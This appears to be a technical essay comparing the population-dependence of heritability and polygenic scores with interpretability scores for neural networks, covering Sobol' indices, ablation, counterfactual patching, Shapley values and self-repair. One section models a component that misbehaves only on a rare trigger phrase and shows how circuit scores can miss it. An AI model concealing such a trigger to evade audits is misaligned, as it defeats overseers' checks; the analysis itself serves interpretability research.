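A polygenic score predicts a trait from a person's DNA. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study, which looks at very many places where people's DNA differs and estimates how much the trait changes with each extra copy of a variant. The score is then a weighted sum:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is the variant's estimated effect. If two variants have estimated effects on height of 0.3 and −0.1 cm, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second has a score of 0.5 cm.

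Researchers can directly test how well these scores carry over by estimating the effects in one group and predicting the trait in another. They usually measure accuracy by incremental R², the additional share of the trait's variance that a model explains when the score is added to facts such as age and sex. If adding the score raises the share from 50% to 60%, the incremental R² is 10%.

Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, cite an accuracy of 24.4% for a polygenic score for height, far below the trait's heritability. One reason for the gap is that the estimated effects contain error, which shrinks as the training sample grows. Another is that many variants in a score are only markers, which people tend to inherit along with a nearby variant that affects the trait. How reliably the two are inherited together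 differs between ancestries, so a score can lose accuracy in a new population even if the heritability and the effects of the causal variants are the same there.

Mostafavi and colleagues avoided most of these differences in ancestry by using only people whom the UK Biobank, a large health database, classes as White British. They trained scores on samples that included all the groups being compared, then tested them on separate people. Accuracy for diastolic blood pressure was about 1.15 times as high in women as in men. For body mass index, it was 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter as in the oldest. For years of schooling, it was twice as high in the quarter with the lowest social status as in the highest. That gap is about as large as the average one between European and East Asian people for scores trained on Europeans.

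Heritability stayed level or rose in groups where the trait's total variance was higher. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the environment varies more in some groups, because that would lower the genetic share of the variance without changing any gene's effect. The genetic correlations between groups were close to 1, so much the same variants mattered in each, but their estimated effects were larger in the groups where the scores were more accurate. A model in which all the effects are scaled up in some groups would fit both findings. It resembles an interaction in which genotypes keep their order while the gaps between them widen.

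The result for schooling needs some caution because adult social status partly depends on education. Sorting people by status restricts the range of schooling within each group, which can itself alter the accuracy. The researchers also picked three traits for which earlier work suggested these characteristics mattered, so their study doesn't show how common such gaps are.

They found another possible obstacle by estimating genetic effects from differences between siblings. Siblings inherit their parents' variants at random, so this method excludes many influences of the parents' own genes and behaviour. For blood pressure, body mass index and hair colour, scores built from these estimates were about as accurate as ordinary scores with similar statistical error. For height, schooling and household income, they were substantially less accurate. Ordinary scores for these traits evidently also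 reflect influences other than the direct effects of a person's own genes, such as how parents raise their children or choose their partners, and these influences may differ between cultures.

### Genetic distance

Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* that polygenic scores become steadily less accurate as people become less genetically similar to the training sample. They trained scores on 371,018 white British people and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. Across 84 traits, the correlation between a person's genetic distance from the training sample and the accuracy of that person's score averaged −0.95 and ranged from −0.71 to −0.97. Even among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth.

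This accuracy comes from a model, however, and not from comparing each person's score with the actual trait:

accuracy = 1 − (remaining uncertainty about the person's genetic value) / (variance of genetic values)

The genetic value is the part of the trait that the person's variants account for. The model assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so the correlation mainly shows how uncertainty grows with distance when the effects don't change. Ding and colleagues call their measure an upper bound. They checked it against measured height by grouping people by distance, and found a similar decline. But they also report that the model overestimated the accuracy of the score for neutrophil count in African Americans. A variant that strongly influences the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is common in people of African ancestry but so rare in the training sample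 that the score doesn't include it.

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained scores for 15 traits on 336,923 people and measured the squared error of each prediction for 69,500 others. Genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error for height. A measure of social deprivation explained more than genetic distance did for most of the traits, though never more than 0.53%.

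These results are compatible with Ding and colleagues' because a single person's error is mostly chance. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and the expected squared error varies between people with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. Knowing each person's expected squared error exactly would then explain only about 0.5% of the variation in actual squared errors. So distance could still matter for groups, even though the low figure shows that it is a poor guide to how wrong one person's prediction will be. The comparison with deprivation shows that ancestry is only one of the things that matter.

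The pattern also differed by trait. When Wang and colleagues grouped people by distance from the training sample, accuracy fell almost steadily for height, but for traits related to white blood cells it dropped to nearly zero even a short distance away. They then re-estimated the variants' effects in the closer part of the test sample. The effect reversed direction for 31.7% of the variants in the score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The researchers suggest that natural selection on the immune system has varied across times and places, but they haven't established this.

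Even the direction of the trend can depend on how researchers measure performance. For type 2 diabetes, the share of predicted cases that were real stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances from the training sample, while the share of real cases that the score identified generally increased at large distances.

The reasons for a loss of accuracy also vary. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) examined 52 traits and found that scores trained on Europeans carried over better for biological traits than for behavioural and social ones. Differences in the frequency of variants and in which variants people inherit together explained 82% of the loss in people of African ancestry, but only 25% in people of South Asian ancestry. Much of the loss in people of African ancestry could therefore occur even if the causal variants have the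 same effects, while most of the loss in people of South Asian ancestry needs another explanation. How regularly accuracy declines with distance also depends on the training sample. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026), the correlation between distance and accuracy in predicting whether people start smoking was −0.96 for scores trained on people of European ancestry and −0.33 for those trained on people of African ancestry.

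Geneticists can therefore be certain in principle that a variance share or a score's accuracy depends on the population, but they have to measure how much it does for each trait and each new group. They could not have predicted the twofold gap in schooling from genetic distance alone, because it appeared among people of very similar ancestry.

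## Attribution scores as averages over inputs

Lewontin's equation for genotype and environment is a special case of a decomposition that works for any function with random inputs, whether those are genes and temperatures or features of a prompt. His arithmetic therefore applies to a neural network wherever researchers measure importance as a share of variance. Most circuit studies use other scores, but these are also averages over inputs, so a weaker version of the argument still holds.

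### The ANOVA decomposition

Let f(X) be an output that depends on inputs X₁ to Xₚ, each drawn independently from its own distribution. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, write it as a sum:

f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(X)

- f₀ = E[f(X)] is the mean output over the whole input distribution.
- fᵢ(Xᵢ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ] − f₀ is the main effect of one input. It is the mean output among cases that share a value of Xᵢ, minus the overall mean.
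- fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀ is the interaction of two inputs.
- The remaining terms are interactions of three or more inputs.

With two inputs, genotype and environment, this is Lewontin's equation without the error term.

Because the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f(X). A Sobol' index divides some of these variances by the total. Researchers mostly use two kinds for a single input X_k:

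S_k = Var(E[f(X) | X_k]) / Var(f(X))

T_k = E[Var(f(X) | all inputs except X_k)] / Var(f(X))

The first-order index S_k is the share of variance from the main effect of X_k. The total index T_k adds every interaction that involves X_k, so it is never smaller than S_k. In the example of the crossing genotypes with half of environments hot, genotype has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5, which equal the heritabilities under the two definitions.

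S_k depends on the input distribution in three places. The inner average runs over the other inputs, so the effect of X_k depends on which of their values are common. The outer variance depends on how often each value of X_k occurs, and the denominator depends on the distribution of every input. T_k depends on the distribution in the same three places, but its inner step is the variance and its outer step is the average. Because f does not depend on the distribution but the indices do, the same network can have very different indices on two sets of prompts.

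### A component that matters only when a trigger is present

Suppose a network's output is

Y = u + g·w

One component carries u, which has variance 1. Another carries g·w, where w has mean 0 and variance 100. The switch g is 1 when the prompt contains a trigger, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise. The variables u, w and g are independent. A real example would be a model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase.

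Since g is always 0 or 1, g² = g, and the variance of g·w is E[g]·E[w²] = 100q. Its share of the output variance is therefore 100q/(1 + 100q):

| Probability of the trigger | Variance of the output | Share from the component carrying g·w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 98% |

A circuit that omits this component looks 99% complete when the trigger occurs once in 10,000 prompts. On prompts that contain the trigger, the missing component accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. The network is the same in every row of the table. Drawing more prompts from the first distribution would only make the estimate of the component's 1% share more precise, because 1% is the correct answer for that distribution.

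The trigger is even harder to detect than the component. Because w averages zero, the presence of the trigger g doesn't change the expected output. So g has no main effect, and its first-order index is 0 at every value of q, even though it switches on the largest source of variance. The main effect of w is q·w, with variance 100q², and the interaction between g and w is (g − q)·w, with variance 100q(1 − q). The interaction gives g a total index of 0.49 when q is 0.5 and 0.01 when q is 0.0001. An analysis limited to main effects would miss the trigger in both cases, and one that included interactions would still give it a low score when q is 0.0001.

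### Testing how far an index can move

A researcher who is unsure of the input distribution can check how much the indices depend on it. In a companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), Hart and Gremaud search for the nearby distributions that change the indices most. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the indices from a sample of inputs and outputs.
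2. Divide the space of inputs into regions, using an algorithm that splits it where the output varies most. Each region must contain at least 50 samples.
3. For each region, calculate whether giving it more probability would raise or lower the index. This is a derivative of the index with respect to the input distribution.
4. Raise the probability of the regions that push the index one way and lower the probability of the others.
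5. Recalculate the indices by reweighting the existing samples, and reject any shift that increases the relative sampling error by more than a factor of 1.5.

The procedure needs no new runs of the model. A researcher can treat an input as unimportant if its index is close to zero and stays there under a shift, but should be cautious if the index rises.

One of their tests used f = 1.5X₁ + 1.25X₂ + X₃, with independent inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The total indices were 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. One shift in the input distribution lowered all three without changing their relative sizes, while another lowered the first and raised the other two. The function has no interactions, so the result agrees with the additive example from genetics, where the shares changed but the effects didn't.

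Hart and Gremaud also tested the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere. When all parameters were evenly distributed, two were clearly the most influential, but the sizes of their indices and their relative importance were uncertain. They then changed the distribution of a third parameter so that some of its values became rare. The algorithm never divided the space along that parameter, which limited the procedure to very small shifts, and the indices looked robust. They had to adjust the regions to correct for this.

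The same limitation matters for the trigger. In another of their tests, the largest acceptable shift had size 0.33, which raises or lowers the density by about a third in each region. A shift of that size would roughly double the odds of the trigger. If q started at 0.0001, the component's share would rise from 1% to 2%, so it would still look unimportant. And if fewer than 50 sampled prompts contained the trigger, no region could isolate them. The procedure is useful when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong, but it can't show what happens on inputs that are missing from the sample.

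### What ablation measures

Ablation has a direct connection to variance when a component simply adds to the output. Let Y = A + R, where A is the component's contribution, with mean μ, and R is everything else. Replacing A by its mean changes the output by A − μ, and the average squared change is

E[(A − μ)²] = Var(A)

This is the definition of variance, so mean-ablating an additive component measures exactly its variance. In the trigger example, ablating g·w gives 100q. If A is also independent of R, dividing this variance by Var(Y) gives the component's Sobol' index.

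Other replacement values give other answers, even in this simplest case:

| Replacement for A | Population that supplies it | Average squared change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Var(A) + μ² |
| Mean over the test prompts | The test prompts | Var(A) |
| Mean ν over other prompts | A reference dataset | Var(A) + (μ − ν)² |
| Value on another random test prompt | The test prompts | 2·Var(A) |
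| Value on a paired counterfactual prompt x′ | The pairs | E[(A(x) − A(x′))²] |
| Constant that minimises the squared change | The test prompts | Var(A) |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction between the first two rows. Zero ablation removes both a head's mean output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head writes nearly the same large value on every prompt, it will seem important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

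The factor of 2 for a random test prompt is related to a general formula for the total index, T_k. For independent inputs, T_k is half the average squared change in f(X) from replacing X_k with a new random draw, divided by Var(f(X)). The formula holds even if the effects aren't additive. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use it to score parts of a transformer by swapping in activations from other prompts.

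But the components of a transformer are neither additive nor independent. Later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, and Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. Guo and colleagues bound how far their score can be from a true Sobol' index, and the bound loosens as the activations become more dependent. They also flag any score above 1, because a true index cannot exceed 1.

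### Ratios of average effects

Recovered logit difference, the usual score for a circuit, is a ratio of averages over the prompts, not a share of variance. The faithfulness formula from *MIB* is also a ratio of averages over the prompts.

We can rewrite that formula to show how it depends on the prompts. Let d(x) be the gap between the full model and the empty circuit on prompt x, and let r(x) be the fraction of this gap that the circuit closes. Then

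f = E[r(x)·d(x)] / E[d(x)]

So faithfulness is a weighted average of r(x), in which prompts with a larger gap count for more. The score depends on how common each kind of prompt is, unless r(x) is the same on every prompt.

Suppose the gap is the same on all prompts, and a circuit closes all of it on ordinary prompts but none of it on the fraction q of prompts that contain a trigger. Its faithfulness is then 1 − q, which is 99.99% when q is 0.0001 and 50% when q is 0.5. At the lower value of q, the failure reduces the score by only 0.01 percentage points, compared with the 1% of variance missing in the earlier example. The loss is smaller because an ordinary average doesn't give large effects extra weight, as variance does by squaring them.

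Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the example Y = u + g·w, w averages zero, so omitting g·w leaves the mean output unchanged at any q. The circuit would therefore get a perfect score based only on mean outputs, even at q = 0.5, where the omitted g·w accounts for 98% of the variance.

The argument therefore works without variance shares, as long as the score averages effects over inputs and the effects differ between those inputs. This version is weaker than Lewontin's in one respect, because an average effect, unlike heritability, changes only if the effect varies. If a researcher shows that ablating a component has the same effect on several kinds of prompt, they can expect the same average for any mix of those kinds.

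### Counterfactual inputs

A circuit claim depends on the population of prompts and on a second population, the counterfactual (or corrupted) inputs, which the researcher decides how to construct. A replacement value, such as a mean, may come from a third population.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It used two kinds of counterfactual, one that changed the symbol labeling the correct answer and one that changed the answer's content. A component that tracks only labels could matter in the first experiment and not in the second, even if the clean prompts are identical.

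Guo and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for recalling facts. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 parts, the attention heads and the MLP of each of its 12 layers. They patched each part at the last token of the prompt, using activations from a donor, a second prompt about another fact. Donors could share the original prompt's subject, its relation (such as "is a citizen of"), or neither.

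| Part of the network | Score when the donor shares neither | Score when it shares the relation | Score when it shares the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer MLP | 0.214 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
| Attention in the tenth layer | 0.067 | little change | 0.014 |

The first-layer MLP's score fell by more than half when the donors shared the relation, and the attention score fell by about four fifths when the donors shared the subject. The researchers conclude that the MLP mainly carries information about the relation and that the attention layer mainly carries information about the subject. Varying the counterfactuals this way is more informative than any single score because it helps show what a component responds to.

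The first-layer MLP also ranked first of the 24 parts when Guo and colleagues swapped in activations from other prompts, called donors, but it ranked ninth under zero ablation. It ranked eleventh and thirteenth on two other standard scores. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the MLP's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the predicted tokens. On factual prompts, swapping in a donor's activation disrupted the output 2.31 times as much as swapping in zero. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, zero was more disruptive. The researchers therefore treat a component's role as dependent on the task, the donors and the measure of output.

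The choice of counterfactual sometimes has a smaller effect. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways to corrupt protein sequences for a model that detects repeated segments. The choice affected how compact the circuits were more than it affected the mechanism behind them.

Researchers can make scores comparable by using the same counterfactuals. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* explains that *MIB* supplies a fixed counterfactual for every prompt. This removes one source of disagreement between methods, but the winning method is still the best only for those pairs of prompts and counterfactuals.

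### Replacement values

The replacement value can change a result even when the model, task and clean prompts stay the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, even though it looks like a natural way to represent absence. A later component may never have received a zero in training.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can damage performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If it loses that information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50%. If it receives the component's value from the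 other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%. Only the first result measures how much the component's information helped.

Their proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output A(x) with the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less expected damage than a*, because the expected damage from a randomly chosen replacement is an average over constants, and a* is the best constant. When the loss is the squared difference and the output is linear in the component, a* is the component's mean. In a real transformer, a* can be far from the mean, and Li and Janson find it by gradient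 descent.

They compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. They attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

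The replacement value affects how good the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less error than the manual one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had 84 to 85% less error. Depending on the ablation method, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the manual circuit is close to the best possible for its size or far from it.

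Li and Janson think optimal ablation is better because it reduces spoofing. Their argument is good when the aim is to measure the value of a component's information, but they acknowledge that the optimised constants might bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. The constants also depend on the prompts. If a trigger is rare, the best constant will suit the prompts without it.

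The choice also mattered in other experiments, though by very different amounts. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, resampling gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, but the difference was clear only when they ablated whole components rather than edges. Faithfulness under mean ablation also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) took circuits found by patching in values from corrupted prompts and scored them again under mean ablation. On a task of completing documentation for code, accuracy was 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated edges, so small circuits, which leave more edges to ablate, would be especially dependent on the method.

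Conclusions about specialisation can also change with the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), on the other hand, found the same result with three replacement values. A model shown examples of addition in which every answer was one too high learned to continue the pattern. When a certain group of heads was ablated, accuracy on this task fell to 0% and the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. A result that holds across several replacements is much less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

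A better-designed measurement can also reduce the dependence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounts for other ablated heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four replacement values.

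### Reference distributions for Shapley values

People who explain a model's predictions in terms of its inputs also have to decide what it means for something to be absent. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. In SHAP the members are the input features, and the earnings are the model's prediction. Features that haven't joined yet still need values, and these come from a reference distribution.

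Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show how this relates to the ANOVA decomposition. When there are three independent features, the Shapley value of the first is

φ₁ = f₁ + ½(f₁₂ + f₁₃) + ⅓f₁₂₃

The feature gets all of its main effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Each of these terms is an average over the reference distribution.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a theorem by the statistician Art Owen that connects Shapley values to Sobol' indices. When Shapley values divide the variance of the output instead of a single prediction, each input gets its main-effect variance, and the inputs in each interaction split that interaction's variance equally. In the trigger example with q = 0.5, w gets 74% of the variance, the trigger 25% and u 2%. With q = 0.0001, u gets 99% and the other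 two get about 0.5% each.

Herren and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for one function, −2X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 0.5X₃, at one input, where all three features equal 1. They changed only the reference distribution:

| Reference distribution | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, centred on 0 | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated features, centred on 0 | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Independent features, centred on the input itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

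In the first row, each feature gets its own coefficient. In the second, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, so learning that X₂ is 1 also raises the expected value of X₁, which lowers the output. The two effects nearly cancel, so X₂ seems not to matter. In the third row, every feature already has its typical value, so the output does not differ from its average and there is nothing to attribute. The function is linear, so none of these differences come from interactions.

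Users of SHAP often justify it with a theorem that the Shapley value is the only division of credit with certain fairness properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that there are many ways to apply the Shapley value to a model, with very different results. Some give credit to features the model doesn't use. The division is unique only for a given game, and the reference distribution is part of what defines the game. Herren and colleagues describe this distribution as "embedded in the estimand itself", the estimand being the quantity a researcher is trying to estimate.

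## Where the comparison between genes and circuits holds and where it fails

Lewontin's argument can be applied to a neural network by matching the terms roughly as follows:

| Genetics | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Genotype | The trained weights |
| Environment | The input |
| Trait | The output, such as a logit difference |
| Norm of reaction | The network's output for every possible input |
| Gene-environment covariance | Dependence among the components' activations |
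| Canalisation | Compensation by other components after an ablation |

The practice of dividing variation among interacting causes carries over from genetics to circuit studies, where the causes are the activations of components, which vary from prompt to prompt. Heritability itself doesn't carry over, because the weights are the same on every prompt. They account for none of the variation in output, so the heritability of a network's behaviour would be zero.

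Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give a formula that makes this precise. Their measure for explaining black-box models is based on twin studies. Suppose a person with genes G and environment E has an imaginary twin with the same environment but other genes, G′, drawn at random from the population. The share of variance that goes with genes is then

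ξ = Var(Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E)) / 2Var(Y)

If G stands for a network's weights, the "twins" are the same network and give the same output on every prompt, so ξ is 0. If G stands for one of several independent activations, ξ is that activation's total Sobol' index.

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) uses a similar mapping, with weights as DNA, instructions and context as environment, and behaviour as the trait. Jeong compared four models in a simulated economy, so the weights did vary. The model an agent ran on clearly affected its survival rate (p = 0.00005). The language condition had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.235), but there was fairly weak evidence that it interacted with the model (p = 0.039). These results are about whole models, and Gao and Zhao applied their measure to income inequality. Whether Lewontin's argument also holds for the parts of one network depends on how those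 parts behave.

### Interactions between components

In the genetic examples, the effect of a genotype depended on the population only when genes and environment interacted. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching involves interactions of the same kind. Patching changes one component, but information also reaches the output by routes around that component. This gives two causes and four possible outputs:

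| | Component's value from the counterfactual prompt | Component's value from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network runs on the counterfactual prompt | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
| Rest of the network runs on the clean prompt | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

Patching the counterfactual value into the clean run measures Y₁₁ − Y₁₀. Patching the clean value into the counterfactual run measures Y₀₁ − Y₀₀. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

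I = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The same calculation gives an interaction of 8 for the crossing genotypes, because genotype 2 is 4 behind genotype 1 in the cold and 4 ahead in the heat. In the additive example, genotype 2 is 4 ahead in both climates, so the interaction is 0.

If interactions were negligible, both directions of patching would rank a model's attention heads in the same order. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.996 on a task about singular and plural verbs, where the clean and counterfactual prompts differ by one word. On indirect object identification (IOI), it was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15 with unrelated names.

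Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this pattern by proving that the size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything else, and how curved the rest of the computation is between those points. If the computation is linear there, the interaction is zero. Similar prompts therefore make a network look additive, for the same reason that a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. A researcher who tests only pairs of similar prompts could conclude that interactions are small even though they are large for other pairs.

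Researchers often benchmark circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can do well on them without handling the interactions in trained models.

Interactions also affect groups of components. Ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on IOI by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit did. Adding up the heads' separate scores could not have predicted this. The result resembles Lewontin's warning that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance.

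### Dependence among activations

In a network, the counterpart of gene-environment covariance arises because later components read what earlier ones have written.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, layers tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Interventions showed that a layer adjusts how strongly it corrects in response to the previous layer's output. GPT-2, the usual test case for circuits, is in one of the two families without this pattern.

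When contributions cancel, there is no unique way to divide the variance between them. Suppose two layers' contributions to a logit each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.4. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 − 0.8, or 1.2, and the −0.8 belongs to neither layer alone. Geneticists have the same problem when plants' genes lead them to grow in richer soil.

The amount of cancellation depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 clear reversals between neighbouring layers at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The number also rose by about one for every extra 1,000 tokens of context. Measurements on short sentences and on long documents could therefore lead to different conclusions about how independent the layers are.

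Researchers can break this dependence, which is a major advantage over studying a human population. They can patch one layer and hold another at its original value, even if the two always change together in ordinary use. But this may create a combination of activations that no prompt would produce.

### Backup components and canalisation

Like a canalised trait, a network's output can stay nearly constant when a component is removed, because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. The researchers ablated each attention layer on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how later layers changed their contributions to the model's preferred token.

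When layers in the middle of the network were ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers that increased their contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally push down the preferred token and did so less after the ablation. Wang and colleagues had suggested that such backups might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

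Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and to ordinary text from the training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head. An ablation score can therefore depend on the mix of prompts even if the head's direct contribution doesn't.

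Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. For most of the later parts they examined, the contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

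contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the change per unit of dose. A part with a negative γ opposes the core neurons. When an ablation weakens the core signal, this opposition weakens too, which looks like a repair. Of the 81 parts the core could influence, 52 had a reliably negative γ and 16 had a reliably positive one. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each part's range.

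If this account is right, researchers could predict much of the compensation from a few measurements. The noise that Rushing and Nanda found would also come partly from the ablations themselves, such as when setting a neuron to zero removes a different share of its signal on each prompt. However, the evidence comes mostly from one task. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so their analysis is local, and they claim a straight line only for the normal range of doses between −1 and 1.

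Measurements of an intact model can miss backups like those in the IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three Name Mover heads together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that measures one component at a time in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues would reply that real backups are not dormant. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed their straight-line rule, and all seven had a negative γ.

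The comparison with canalisation is imperfect. Natural selection could have favoured canalisation because it protects against conditions the species has often met, but a language model never has a layer removed in use. McGrath and colleagues therefore found this robustness to layer removal puzzling, and speculated that it helps during training.

### Testing a network on any prompt

A network's norm of reaction is far easier to measure than a person's. A researcher can run the same weights on any prompt, as many times as necessary, without one run affecting the next. As McGrath and colleagues point out, the researcher also knows the causal model down to the individual parameter and can carry out long chains of interventions and read every variable. However, the parameters have no obvious meaning.

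Gao and Zhao note that data usually can't fully determine measures such as ξ, because each case is observed under only one set of conditions. This limit doesn't apply to a network, because researchers can run the same case again under different conditions.

One possible objection to the comparison is that anyone who doubts whether a finding applies to a new prompt can test it on that prompt. This objection holds for any prompt that somebody thinks of. Rai and colleagues learned that their circuit failed on questions about the eighth object by trying such questions.

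But nobody can try every prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, about 10²⁷ would, and real prompts are usually much longer than ten tokens.

Prompts also lack a natural order. A biologist who has measured flies' survival at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C can reasonably guess what it would be at 19°C. A new prompt doesn't lie between two tested ones on any comparable scale, and a one-word edit can completely change the right answer. Researchers can construct scales inside the network, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their doses, but each covers only one kind of change.

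Researchers can sample a network's norm of reaction on any inputs they like, but their choice determines the input distribution, so the finding is still local to that distribution. Unlike human geneticists, they can extend the sample as soon as somebody suspects a gap.

### Claims read from the weights

A fact about the weights is true whatever the prompt. If mechanism claims could rest on weights alone, they would escape Lewontin's argument entirely.

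Researchers can learn some things about a model from its weights alone. Each neuron writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction. Multiplying this direction by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. Ahmad and colleagues used this method to find parts of the four models they studied that are associated with words such as "true", "false" and "lie", without running any prompts.

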